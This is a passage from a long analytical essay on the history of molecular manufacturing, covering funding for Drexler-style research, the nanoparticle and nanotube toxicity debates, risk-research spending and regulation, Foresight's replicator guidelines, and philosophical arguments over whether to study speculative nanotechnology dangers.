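Britain moved first, in 2007, when its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council awarded £2.5 million through a program on the "software control of matter" to develop a machine that could build materials molecule by molecule. The researchers planned to use microscope probes to prompt molecules to assemble themselves, so the method was only partly Drexler's. One of them nevertheless credited his ideas from the 1980s and said that success would redefine nanotechnology "as it should have been". In 2008 the same council funded a proposal by the physicist Philip Moriarty called "Digital Matter? Towards Mechanised Mechanosynthesis" (cited in Kaiser et al.). Its title kept the Drexler camp's own word, mechanosynthesis, for chemistry done by mechanical positioning.

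These grants are evidence that scientists did not always reject the idea when they recognized it. They also suggest that the stigma was weaker in Britain, or that British reviewers cared less about it once someone proposed an actual experiment.

In the United States the change depended heavily on one person, David Forrest, who had known Drexler and Peterson since he was a student at MIT. He joined the Department of Energy's Advanced Manufacturing Office as a technology manager in October 2012, according to the Foresight Institute. The office first called for proposals from small businesses. It then issued a larger call that explicitly covered building by "positional assembly", according to InterNano, a nanomanufacturing information service. The call defined the goal as products in which "every atom is at its specified location relative to the other atoms".

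Zyvex Labs, in *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, welcomed the call as the first time a US agency had offered money explicitly for this purpose. Zyvex, a Texas company, had helped pay for the roadmap and had already won some federal contracts for related work. It had an interest in praising the program, but it was also well placed to know of any earlier one.

Stigma explains part of this history well. Explicit funding for molecular manufacturing arrived when a longtime Foresight member could offer it, and the justification was energy efficiency. But if Zyvex is right, no program explicitly funded it in the 1990s either, when Smalley and Chu were still giving keynote talks at Foresight's conferences. In that case, the exclusion could at most have kept such funding from starting.

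The terms of the calls fit the third explanation. A fiscal 2018 notice on the National Nanotechnology Initiative's website invited small businesses to design and build a critical part of a molecular machine, provided they could show how it would work in a larger system for "molecular assembly". Better microscope tips also qualified. Officials were by then willing to support something close to Drexler's goal, but not theoretical work alone.

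*A Platform Technology for High-throughput Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2018) proposed funding for one of the department's projects, work at the University of Texas at Dallas on faster devices for atomic-scale manufacturing. By 2020 the department was reporting the Dallas project, and others at Zyvex and the University of California, Los Angeles, under the NNI's heading for nanomanufacturing. So the program that had developed without Drexler's vision now included a small part of it. The summary of a talk by Kaarsberg, *AMO's Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*, lists "molecular assembler tips" and "diamondoid tools" among the projects, though Foresight published the summary and may have chosen the words.

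### Private firms and a Nobel Prize

Private investors do not need other scientists' approval, so the companies they fund provide a partial test of how much stigma mattered. If professional disapproval had been the only obstacle, companies with patient owners should have progressed quickly, but Zyvex and CBN Nano Technologies have progressed slowly. Zyvex's work still relied partly on public contracts and matching funds from Texas. CBN demonstrated carbon placement only in the mid-2020s, after its researchers had got around the problem of unknown tips. This suggests that the technical obstacle was real, but also that a determined group could overcome it, which critics who thought the whole approach hopeless would not have expected.

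The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for molecular machines, is only weak evidence for either side. Chemists had clearly not turned against molecular machines as such, but Stoddart and his fellow winners made theirs in solution by largely conventional methods, not by mechanical placement. Some years earlier, Rip and van Amerom had noticed that researchers on molecular machines avoided any reference to Drexler's use of the term. These researchers had plenty of work that didn't depend on his ideas, since they could make a molecule, test it and publish the result.

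### How much research the exclusion cost

If agencies paid for related research under other names, searching their budgets for "molecular manufacturing" will exaggerate the loss. Work on molecular motors, DNA structures and atomic-scale lithography went ahead, but these projects lacked a common aim. A chemist with a grant for a molecular motor has no reason to ask whether it could work in a factory alongside a thousand other parts, although Drexler's proposal depends on the answer. The loss was therefore probably greatest in work that connects components: designs for whole systems, simulations of the kind Jones wanted, and early experiments chosen because a later machine would need them.

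The lack of a starting point seems to explain more of the gap than stigma does. It explains why there was no program before 2000, why the Department of Energy eventually chose the kind of work it did, and why the private firms progressed slowly. Implausibility explains why so few scientists wanted to try, though the British grants show that reviewers would sometimes fund a serious attempt. Stigma also made a starting point harder to find, because researchers need funding to look for one. The National Research Council recommended supporting experiments in 2006, but explicit American funding came only after Forrest arrived in 2012. That delay of six years or more is the best evidence that the exclusion harmed research.

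If the NNI's agencies had set aside 1 percent of their spending from 2005 to 2014, it would have come to about $160 million, almost nine times the Department of Energy's grants. With that much money, researchers might well have placed carbon atoms mechanically some years earlier. They might also have found that several of Jones's six problems were fatal, which would have been worth knowing. It is much less likely that they would have built anything like an assembler, because nearly all of the engineering would have remained even if the first reactions had worked.

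Quantum computing offers a way to test this judgment. In the 1990s it too was a theory about machines that nobody could build, but nobody feared that a quantum computer would consume the biosphere. The scientists who first placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon, in 2004, were working toward a quantum computer, and they needed scanning-probe skills close to those that mechanosynthesis requires. A historian could compare grant applications that proposed similar experiments for the two purposes, and then follow the careers of the students who did the work. Drexler's complaint would be much weaker if reviewers scored the experiments alike and the students found similar jobs. If the same experiment did worse whenever its stated purpose was molecular manufacturing, he would have the evidence he did not offer in 2004.

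## The case that attention moved to the real hazards

One defense of the field's leaders is that rejecting gray goo let them focus on the risks of nanoparticles, which companies were already selling in products such as sunscreen. It draws largely on the work of Andrew Maynard, a physicist who co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. He later became chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center in Washington and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up in 2005 to study the technology's risks.

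Two decades after the gray goo scare, Maynard and a colleague looked back in The Conversation, a news site written by academics, under the heading "How nanotech got it right". They recall that people in the field feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Some of the dangers raised, including gray goo, were speculative, but researchers and officials increasingly worked on tangible ones. Maynard compares the work to whack-a-mole, because every solution seemed to bring a new problem. The two credit the resulting partnerships and technical standards with laying the foundation for the industry to thrive, and recommend the approach to AI developers.

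They do not say outright that the field had to reject gray goo before it could do any of this. Their account supports the rejection only if the hazards were real, the response was adequate, and rejecting gray goo helped the field respond.

### Why size can change toxicity

Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass. That can be misleading for particles that do not dissolve, because the body mainly reacts to their surfaces, and a gram of small particles has far more surface than a gram of large ones. In *Nanotechnology*, a July 2006 report on research strategy, Maynard compared particles 2,000 nanometers across with particles 20 nanometers across. The smaller ones are 100 times narrower, so the same mass contains a million (100^3) times as many particles, with 100 times the total surface area.

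He applied this to a British forecast that manufacturers would produce 58,000 metric tons of engineered nanomaterials a year between 2011 and 2020. If the hazard depends on surface area, that amount is equivalent to 5.8 million tons of the coarser material. If it depends on the number of particles, the equivalent is 58 billion tons. Maynard rounded these to 5 million and 50 billion. The two answers differ by a factor of 10,000, and toxicologists did not yet know which measure to use.

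Small particles can also reach places that larger ones cannot. Maynard cited evidence that some pass from the lungs into the blood, and that some enter cells and damage them. In a 1995 experiment, rats died 30 minutes after exposure to an amount of nanosized particles that would have counted as a safe daily dose in a more conventional form. The researchers were not studying nanotechnology, and nobody planned to sell those particles. Maynard used the case to warn of "rude surprises", but he expected most products to be relatively safe.

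### Nanotubes and asbestos

The main concern about carbon nanotubes was their shape. Asbestos fibers are dangerous because they are thin enough to travel deep into the lungs, too durable to dissolve, and often too long for the body to remove. Immune cells called macrophages normally clear particles by swallowing them, but a macrophage cannot close around a fiber longer than about 15 or 20 micrometers, so it leaks digestive chemicals that inflame the tissue nearby. Long fibers also lodge in the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Some nanotubes are similarly long, stiff and durable, but others are short or curl into tangles that a macrophage can swallow.

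In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues, including Maynard, published a mouse study testing the comparison. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavity, which has the same kind of lining as the chest. Two of their nanotube samples contained many long fibers, and two were short or tangled. Other mice received long or short fibers of brown asbestos, or carbon black, whose particles are not fibers.

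The researchers examined the mice after one day and after seven. The long nanotubes and the long asbestos fibers caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clusters of immune cells around material the body cannot remove. The short and tangled nanotubes and the carbon black had little or no such effect. The nanotubes and the carbon black were all made of carbon, so the fibers' length and stiffness probably made the difference.

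The experiment lasted only a week, too short to show that nanotubes cause cancer, and because the injections bypassed the lungs, it did not show that workers could inhale a harmful amount. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one stiff type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats that inhaled this type for two years developed more lung cancers than unexposed rats, though not mesothelioma. The hazard was therefore real, but only for certain materials, and the label "nano" is a poor guide to whether a material is dangerous.

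### The Royal Society report

The most influential early review of these hazards began in Britain during the gray goo publicity. In June 2003, soon after the press reported Prince Charles's worries, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study. According to the foreword to HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005), the purpose was a dialogue with the public that would lead to regulation that addressed people's concerns and still allowed the technology to develop. Campaigners at Corporate Watch (2004) suspected that Sainsbury really wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe.

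If so, he was disappointed. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), published that July, supported the technology but found an immediate need for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. It treated nanoparticles as one small area of a large field. Its concern was mainly about particles that could get loose, since people are unlikely to inhale those fixed inside a computer chip.

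The two academies recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if they had already approved it in bulk. They said that factories and laboratories should handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and that nobody should release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted ground until researchers had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also wanted independent scientists to review the safety of nanoparticles in consumer products such as cosmetics, and labels to list them. They rejected a moratorium and regarded self-copying machines as too remote a prospect to affect regulation.

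Corporate Watch thought the report vindicated the critics. The government accepted much of the report but declined to fund the dedicated research center the academies wanted, and left toxicologists to compete for ordinary grants. In 2007 its own advisers on the Council for Science and Technology found that the government had spent only about £600,000 a year on research into how nanomaterials affect health and the environment.

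### Counting the safety money

American spending on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research offers a better test, because several groups counted the same money. This research studies whether nanoscale materials harm people or the environment. For 2005, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies found $11 million in research highly relevant to risk, about 1 percent of the NNI's budget. NNI officials put the figure at about $40 million a year under the government's strict definition. They also mentioned $100 million with other relevant work included, but according to the project they did not document that figure.

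Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006) describes how Maynard presented the problem in Washington. He unscrewed a jar of calcium powder containing nanoparticles, let a puff rise into the air and asked the audience whether it was safe to breathe. He held up a face cream containing buckyballs, carbon molecules shaped like soccer balls, and said he did not know whether that was safe either. He wanted the government to spend at least $100 million on targeted risk research over two years and to have health and environmental agencies lead it. He doubted that a program founded to promote nanotechnology would investigate its dangers as vigorously as its benefits.

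Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 2006 figures project by project. Their March 2008 report, also called *Nanotechnology*, covered the five agencies responsible for 96 percent of reported EHS spending. The auditors judged that 22 of the 119 projects the agencies had listed were not mainly about risk. Many of those 22 were about using nanotechnology to filter water or clean contaminated soil, which is useful but does not show whether the particles are safe.

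The auditors blamed the accounting system. In 2005 officials had replaced a budget category for environmental improvement with one for research on risks, so agencies with unfinished cleanup projects had nowhere else to put them. The official total also omitted some relevant work, including 15 studies at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one of them on whether titanium dioxide in sunscreen passes through the skin. The total was therefore unreliable, but the audit does not suggest that anyone meant to inflate it.

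A month later, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies gave a much lower figure in *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, counting only work highly relevant to questions such as what makes a material harmful and how people can use it safely. The project had already criticized a second official figure, $68 million, in *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short*.

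| Count for fiscal 2006 | Projects | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI research strategy | – | $68 million | 5.2% |
| NNI budget figures | – | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| GAO audit, five agencies | 97 | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | 62 | $13 million | 1.0% |

The project was campaigning for more money, and "highly relevant" is a matter of judgment. But the auditors asked only what each study was for, not how much it would help. Their data also give the project some support. Of the 25 studies on nanomaterials in the environment, three addressed the need federal officials had ranked highest and 11 addressed the one ranked fourth. By the project's count, European countries spent nearly $24 million on risk research in the same year.

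Spending on risk research then rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, according to official figures cited in *Settling into the midstream?* by the political scientist Christopher Bosso (2016). GAO auditors later put the 2010 share at about 5 percent of nanotechnology funding, though for 18 percent of the projects they reviewed, they still could not tell whether risk was the main subject. In 2008 Bart Gordon, chairman of the House science committee, had proposed a minimum of 10 percent, or about $150 million a year, but Congress never passed the reauthorization bills of that period.

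These figures are more consistent with a slow shift from a very low base than with a prompt turn to the field's real problems. Maynard was much less satisfied at the time than he later became. In testimony to the House, Maynard (2008) contrasted the "hubris" surrounding nanotechnology funding with the "sobering reality" of $13 million for risk research.

### Research on social effects

The government also paid for research on how nanotechnology might affect work, privacy and other parts of social life. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) argued that scholars who specialized in such questions had ignored nanotechnology until there was money for studying it. Writers published at least 37 novels about nanotechnology between 1985 and 2000, but academic databases show little if any interest from the social sciences and humanities during the 1990s. The books that Bennett and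 Sarewitz listed as never mentioning nanotechnology included one by Sarewitz himself.

The "too little" refers to the about $10 million that the National Science Foundation spent on social research in the program's first four years, under 0.4 percent of the about $2.7 billion the NNI spent in that time. By law, the Human Genome Project spent 5 percent of its money on such research. The same share of the NNI's spending would have been $135 million. The research also came too late to influence how people first discussed nanotechnology, because Drexler, Joy, environmental campaigners and science fiction writers had defined the issues before scholars arrived. Bennett and Sarewitz thought this was one reason nanotechnology had gained a 15-year head start on serious thinking about how to govern it.

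But they also saw an advantage in the delay. Social researchers on the genome project had worked apart from the laboratories, with no clear way to affect decisions. The congressional staff who drafted the 2003 nanotechnology law noticed this and required research centers to combine social and laboratory research as far as possible, which one staff member called "common sense". Senate staff also had a local motive for wanting a national center, because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, would be well placed to win it.

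Bennett and Sarewitz belonged to the community that would receive any extra money, and a small budget does not prove that the research was inadequate. The dates they give are better evidence. The NNI promised to study social effects when it began in 2000, following the example of the genome project, and held its first workshop on them that September, when the campaign against Drexler's ideas had barely started. The rejection of gray goo therefore cannot explain why the program took up the subject.

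### What regulators did

American regulators mostly fitted nanomaterials into existing laws. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. The EPA announced in 2008 that carbon nanotubes could count as new chemicals, and it has restricted how companies use many of them. But it did not treat a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new if the molecules were the same, although the British academies had recommended doing so. A 2017 rule required companies to report what they knew about the production, exposure and hazards of certain nanoscale materials, but did not require new safety tests.

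Federal workplace researchers went further, though their limits were only recommendations. In 2011 they advised a limit of 0.3 milligrams of ultrafine titanium dioxide per cubic meter of air, compared with 2.4 milligrams for coarser particles of the same chemical. In 2013 they advised a limit of 1 microgram per cubic meter for carbon nanotubes and nanofibers.

Bosso reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and concluded that fundamental reform was unlikely unless people perceived a crisis. According to Bosso, when AOL News accused the government in 2010 of neglecting the dangers of nanoparticles, officials pointed to the growth in EHS spending and said regulators should balance an "essentially theoretical risk" against products, growth and jobs.

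The European Union wrote more rules specifically for nanomaterials. Its 2009 cosmetics regulation requires labels to mark such ingredients "(nano)", and the EU later required the same for food. Since 2020, companies registering a chemical under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, have had to provide specific information on its nanoscale forms. According to the Congressional Research Service, a European Parliament committee voted in 2014 for a draft report proposing a moratorium on nanomaterials in food.

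In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, a food coloring that contains some nanoscale particles, after its food safety agency said it could not rule out that the coloring could damage DNA. The US still allowed it in food in 2025. An EU ban on several nanomaterials in cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper, took effect in two stages that year, in February and November.

At the start of 2026, the EU had separate labeling and data requirements for nanomaterials, while the United States still relied mainly on its general chemical, food and workplace laws. Neither had a comprehensive nanotechnology law. Both had done more than regulators did in the early decades of synthetic pesticides, a comparison Bosso makes in nanotechnology's favor. But the main European rules came long after the products, and the absence of a known epidemic is weak evidence of success because any diseases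 from nanomaterials could take decades to appear, as asbestos diseases do.

### Whether rejecting gray goo helped

Toxicologists' research on small particles did not depend on the field's leaders rejecting Drexler. Some of the research Maynard relied on dates from 1992 and 1995, and much of the evidence the ETC Group collected in 2003 came from studies of air pollution. Insurers had their own reason to care, because asbestos claims had cost them heavily. In 2004 Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, published a report on nanotechnology's unknown risks that cited asbestos as a warning.

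The ETC Group's report had covered both kinds of danger, so campaigners did not have to choose between them either. Public alarm about gray goo seems to have helped the work on toxicity, since Sainsbury commissioned the British study while newspapers were writing about gray goo. American funding for risk research also grew mainly after 2005, when Maynard's project, members of Congress and the auditors were all pressing for it. Maynard wrote in 2006 that he saw little evidence of NNI officials using their influence to increase risk research significantly. If rejecting gray goo had freed those officials to work on real hazards, they should have needed less outside pressure.

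Fear of a public backlash explains more. In the early papers Bosso reviewed, writers repeatedly described genetically modified food as the mistake to avoid. A single product could revive the fear. In 2006 a German company recalled Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and tile, after users reported breathing problems. The spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles, but for a while almost every mainstream news story about nanotechnology mentioned it.

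The rejection probably did help in a smaller way. Once scientists had told reporters that toxicity was the plausible danger, it was harder for them to neglect it. Researchers could also raise concerns about nanoparticles with less risk of sounding like Joy or Crichton. Maynard seems to have felt this risk, because he took care to say in his 2006 report that he gave no credence to the "science-fiction fantasy" of self-replicating nanobots.

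Rejecting gray goo therefore probably had more effect on how comfortably scientists could talk about nanoparticles than on whether anyone would study them. Toxicologists, campaigners and insurers would very likely have made sure the research happened anyway, perhaps with more quarreling. The field's leaders could also have supported this research without dropping the larger questions. The feasibility study that the House wanted would have taken almost nothing from the toxicology budget, which was small for other reasons.

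## What happened to the study of the larger dangers

Outside groups pressed for research on the risks of nanoparticles, but few did so for the larger dangers of runaway replication, new weapons, arms races and surveillance. After the mainstream program dropped these questions, most of the people still working on them expected molecular manufacturing to succeed.

### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight had started on its safety rules before the public became alarmed. Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and nine others drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Jacobstein (2006) recalls in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the rules, that the group was still debating whether to publish widely when Joy's essay came out. Foresight invited Joy to discuss the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.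 The first public version came out on June 14, 2000.

The group modeled its guidelines on the rules that the National Institutes of Health wrote for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. The Foresight Institute guidelines gave designers several ways to keep replicators from copying themselves in the wild. A machine might depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so it would fail if it escaped. It might carry no instructions of its own and copy itself only while an operator broadcast them. Designers could also program it to stop working on a set date.

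Another rule was meant to keep the machines from evolving. Bacteria evolve because a small copying error sometimes leaves a cell alive but slightly different. Foresight wanted designers to encrypt each machine's blueprint so that any error would scramble the whole thing. A bad copy would then be useless and could not become a new strain. Copying systems would also have to leave audit trails.

Foresight wanted to restrict the means of molecular manufacturing to developers who had accepted the rules, but to let anyone have the products unless they threatened global security. Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, went further, saying in Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that agencies, "even military ones", should refuse to fund advanced work unless the researchers pledged to comply. Jacobstein later wrote that open discussion of long-term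 risks and regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

These rules would help prevent accidents if developers followed them. They offered much less protection against someone who wanted to do harm, and the group could not agree on a treaty. One argument against a treaty was that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. That worry is reasonable, but it applies even more to voluntary guidelines. The 2006 version added that governments can partly control nuclear weapons by controlling their materials, whereas molecular manufacturing would use carbon, which is everywhere.

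### Factories without replicators

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal Nanotechnology. Their argument starts with what a free-living replicator would have to do: find raw materials and energy, process them, make all its own parts, and carry and read the instructions for all of this, in a body too small to see. A factory like the one in *Nanosystems* can give each machine just one of these jobs, while people supply the chemicals and instructions. The Foresight Institute explained that a machine removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket."

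Such a factory could still expand production quickly because tools can make more tools, much as a blacksmith's tools led to machine tools. This is why the title includes the word "exponential". But the growth would depend on people continuing to supply the factory.

The factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators, so nobody trying to make products would have a reason to build the swarm. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, concluded that there was no incentive to do the difficult engineering that "anything remotely like a runaway replicator" would require. He still thought that physical law allowed one, so the paper showed only that gray goo could hardly arise by accident unless someone had first deliberately built a machine that was harder to make and less useful than the factory.

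Phoenix and Drexler were comparing the efficiency of two machines that nobody had built, which weakens their argument. Their conclusion is still plausible, since a machine that has to survive in the wild needs abilities that a factory machine doesn't. But somebody who wants a weapon has different incentives from a manufacturer. Jacobstein thought a sophisticated group of terrorists could, "with considerable difficulty", engineer replicators that would spread in nature. Drexler was more worried about weapons that did not copy themselves, which the same factories could make cheaply.

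He failed to get this across. The Institute of Physics, whose publishing arm produced the journal, titled its press release "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". According to Drexler, the Sydney Morning Herald then reported that the scientist who had first raised the alarm now saw "nothing to fear from nanotechnology". Two sentences later it reported that he saw a "far more serious danger" in powerful non-replicating weapons, so readers got his warning, but in a form that made him seem to contradict himself.

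Drexler blamed hysteria, but in the same article he called gray goo "an obsolete distraction", which a reader who had heard of no other danger could easily mistake for an all-clear. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits in 1986 without the risks, but if he could start again, he would choose a duller name than "gray goo", perhaps "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also talk about desktop factories much sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

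Foresight rewrote its guidelines to match the paper. One new rule in the 2004 version was that designs for molecular manufacturing should use no self-replicating machines. That version also asked professionals, companies and governments to score themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule.

### Weapons, arms races and surveillance

Phoenix also worked on the dangers of deliberate use. He and Mike Treder, who came from business, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002, according to the center's announcement (2003). Despite its name, the center focused almost entirely on molecular manufacturing. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) summarizes the center's April 2003 report, which listed 11 risks, including gray goo, an unstable arms race between two countries, and weapons and surveillance devices that were small, cheap and very numerous.

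The fear of an arms race comes from how quickly one country could pull ahead. Nuclear weapons have helped keep the peace between rivals partly because neither side can expect to win by striking first. If a country's factories could build more factories, a small lead might become overwhelming before the other side could respond, so the country slightly behind would have a reason to attack early. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, warned that such a race could lead to global war and thought some form of international regulation might be necessary.

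Surveillance is an awkward case because the defenses themselves could create it. Drexler's "active shields" would have to watch for hostile replicators everywhere. Lewis (2009) describes Drexler's later worry that such a system would suppress terrorism so well that governments would use it to suppress other kinds of dissent. Foresight was by then exploring an open-source project to develop sensors that would improve security without destroying privacy, which seems a very small response to the problem.

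The effort was small. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis in 2007, called the center "a two-man operation" and described Foresight as "badly adrift", with three presidents in three years. Treder and Phoenix also damaged their case by calling molecular manufacturing a "near-future development". It had not arrived by 2026, and readers who doubted the date had good reason to doubt their other claims.

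### Nordmann's objection

The best argument for leaving these questions alone came from Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany who had no nanotechnology program to protect. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to a pattern of reasoning he called "if and then", in which a writer starts with a guess and, by the end of the sentence, treats it as fact. In one example, which he attributed to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a writer says that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years, then concludes that we have to prepare for a new kind of economy. Nordmann was mainly criticizing the debate about using technology to enhance human beings, but he thought much of the ethics of nanotechnology had the same fault.

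He had two complaints that bear on molecular manufacturing. One was that such writers reverse the burden of proof by treating the fact that nobody has shown the technology to be impossible as reason enough to take it seriously. But many things that break no law of physics are beyond anyone's ability to build. In a talk described in *Against nanoethics*, a post on Jones's blog, Nordmann said he was "overtaxed" as a citizen if he had to prepare for all of them.

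The other complaint was that ethical concern is scarce, so attention to imaginary technologies comes at the expense of real ones. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, along with at least ten books and a dedicated journal. They thought most of the ethical work was too futuristic. Writers worried about devices that could read people's thoughts, for example, while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can alter a patient's mood and personality. Nordmann and Rip also feared that alarming visions would reflect badly on ordinary research. Others agreed. Grunwald, a German philosopher who reviewed the dispute, quotes the slogan of a project called DEEPEN: "Move away from speculative debate!"

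Nordmann was happy for people to use molecular manufacturing as a thought experiment about what they want from technology, as long as they did not mistake it for a forecast.

### The case for looking early

Nordmann and Rip quote the usual reply from the 2007 collection *Nanoethics*, whose editors wrote that even if advanced nanotechnology is a remote possibility, "its scenarios appear so disruptive that ...". On this view, raising a concern that turns out to be irrelevant does less harm than being unprepared.

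A simple calculation shows the strength and weakness of this reply. Suppose a danger has one chance in 10,000 of killing 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, which would justify a good deal of research. If the chance is one in 10 billion, the expected number is 0.01, and the research would be a waste. Nobody knew which probability was closer for gray goo or a molecular arms race. The sensible first step was to narrow the range by studying whether the machines could work and what the obstacles were.

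Nordmann's position supports this step. He contrasted nanotechnology with climate change, where people became convinced that the warming was real before they argued about what to do. He also criticized two writers on human enhancement for making practical recommendations before finding out which new capabilities people might face. He and Rip complained that there was "little incentive or institutional structure to deliver reality checks". The feasibility study that the House wanted in 2003 would have been such a check. So his argument is a good reason not to write detailed treaties for hypothetical factories, but it does not justify refusing to find out whether the factories are possible.

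The complaint about scarce attention is also weaker here than it looks, because a two-man center took up little of the attention available for ethical questions, even if philosophers may have written too much about mind-reading and immortality.

Nordmann suggested that critics could recognize a reasonable scenario by checking whether anyone was already funding research based on it. This test is practical and would give enough warning for most technologies. But it works badly for an idea that funders avoid partly because of its reputation, and it may miss work in private companies that publish little. Its warning can also come too late for a technology that develops quickly once work begins. Nordmann's other examples included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Nordmann called this prospect "incredible".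 He has so far been right that molecular manufacturing could wait, but he was wrong about AI.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took nearly the opposite view to Nordmann's. He argued that complex systems can collapse suddenly, with no warning until it is too late, and that people find it hard to believe in a catastrophe they see as one possible future among many. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, explains that Dupuy therefore wanted people to fix on an image of the future "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive and sufficiently credible" to make them change course. Dupuy thought that the fear of accidental nuclear war may have done this for arms control. Gray goo was repulsive, but most scientists did not find it credible and responded mainly with denial.

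That denial also made further study seem unnecessary. Someone who says that a danger is unlikely can be asked how unlikely it is and what evidence would change the estimate, but if Roco was right that the machines "cannot exist", there was nothing to estimate. The 2006 review rejected that certainty, but Congress had asked for a study only once. No public body seems to have the job of deciding whether the carbon structures built in Ottawa since then should change anyone's mind.

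### Who studies the question now

Very few people seem to work on these dangers today. One of the more useful assessments comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It judged that atomically precise manufacturing, if anyone achieves it, would probably make new weapons substantially easier to develop, and would let people produce them quickly and cheaply from an extremely small manufacturing base. Inspectors now look for large plants and unusual materials, and might find neither. The funder thought that gray goo would require deliberate design, and it was highly uncertain whether anyone could build it. Phoenix and Drexler proposed a similar order of priorities in 2004.

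These dangers do not mean that the technology would do more harm than good. Cheap, clean production might reduce environmental damage and the poverty that contributes to some conflicts. Nobody has reliable estimates of either the harms or the benefits.

So far the neglect has caused no known harm. No one has built replicators that could escape or molecular factories that people might fight over. The tools in Ottawa cannot copy themselves, so the rules that Foresight wrote in 2000 would have had nothing to govern. Some early work also focused on the wrong problem, since those rules dealt mostly with replicators, which Drexler's own designs no longer needed.

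The neglect could still do harm if progress speeds up, because arms control agreements can take years to negotiate and need experts who understand the technology and whom governments trust. A small panel that reviewed the experiments every five years or so would cost very little. It could watch for specific changes, such as a tool that works outside a vacuum or one that builds a working copy of itself, and recommend more serious preparation if it found them.

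## The case that the field misjudged the public

Many of the field's leaders expected fear of gray goo to turn people against nanotechnology, and they hoped to prevent this by rejecting Drexler's machines. But they had very little evidence that ordinary people were frightened. They may have misjudged public opinion because of a best-selling thriller and some headlines about Prince Charles.

Julia Moore, a senior adviser at the National Science Foundation, expected a backlash despite knowing the poll results. *New Technologies* (Moore, 2003), her September speech to federal officials, described the only public polls she knew of, which asked Americans and Europeans whether nanotechnology would make the future better or worse. About a third of the Americans and more than half of the Europeans said they did not know. She concluded that there was "no popular revolt or groundswell of concern",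 but spent much of the speech warning that one could come. She pointed out that Twentieth Century Fox had paid $5 million for the film rights to *Prey*, and imagined a pressure group, the "Coalition for Nano-Free Kids", asking mothers whether sunscreen was more dangerous to their toddlers than the sun.

### The example of genetically modified food

Moore was writing a book about genetically modified (GM) food, which was the example most people in the field had in mind. Companies had promised crops that would end hunger without harming the environment, but many Europeans refused to eat what opponents called "Frankenfood". By Moore's account, 15 years of European research costing more than $60 million found the crops no more dangerous to health than ordinary ones, but this did not win people over. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (July 2003) called a similar rejection of nanotechnology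 the "nightmare scenario" for scientists.

People drew different lessons from GM food. Vicki Colvin told the House Committee on Science in April 2003 that it had gone from "wow" to "yuck", and that nanotechnology could go the same way. Langdon Winner, who testified beside her, blamed Europe's refusal of GM food on "a failure to have an open discussion at the start", according to the blog Technopolis (2003). James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis of the British think tank Demos wanted the public to have more say over new technologies. The Scientist's *Avoiding a nanotech backlash* reported that they too predicted "another public backlash" unless a real debate began soon. The prediction suited both those who wanted to reassure the public and those who wanted to consult it, which may be why so few of them questioned it.

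Many policymakers assumed that Europeans rejected GM food because they thought it was poisonous. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, called this a misreading. Historians and sociologists had traced the opposition more to distrust of institutions after Britain's mad cow disease crisis, and to anxiety about globalization and unaccountable companies. Corporations seemed to get the benefits of the crops while consumers and the environment bore any risks.

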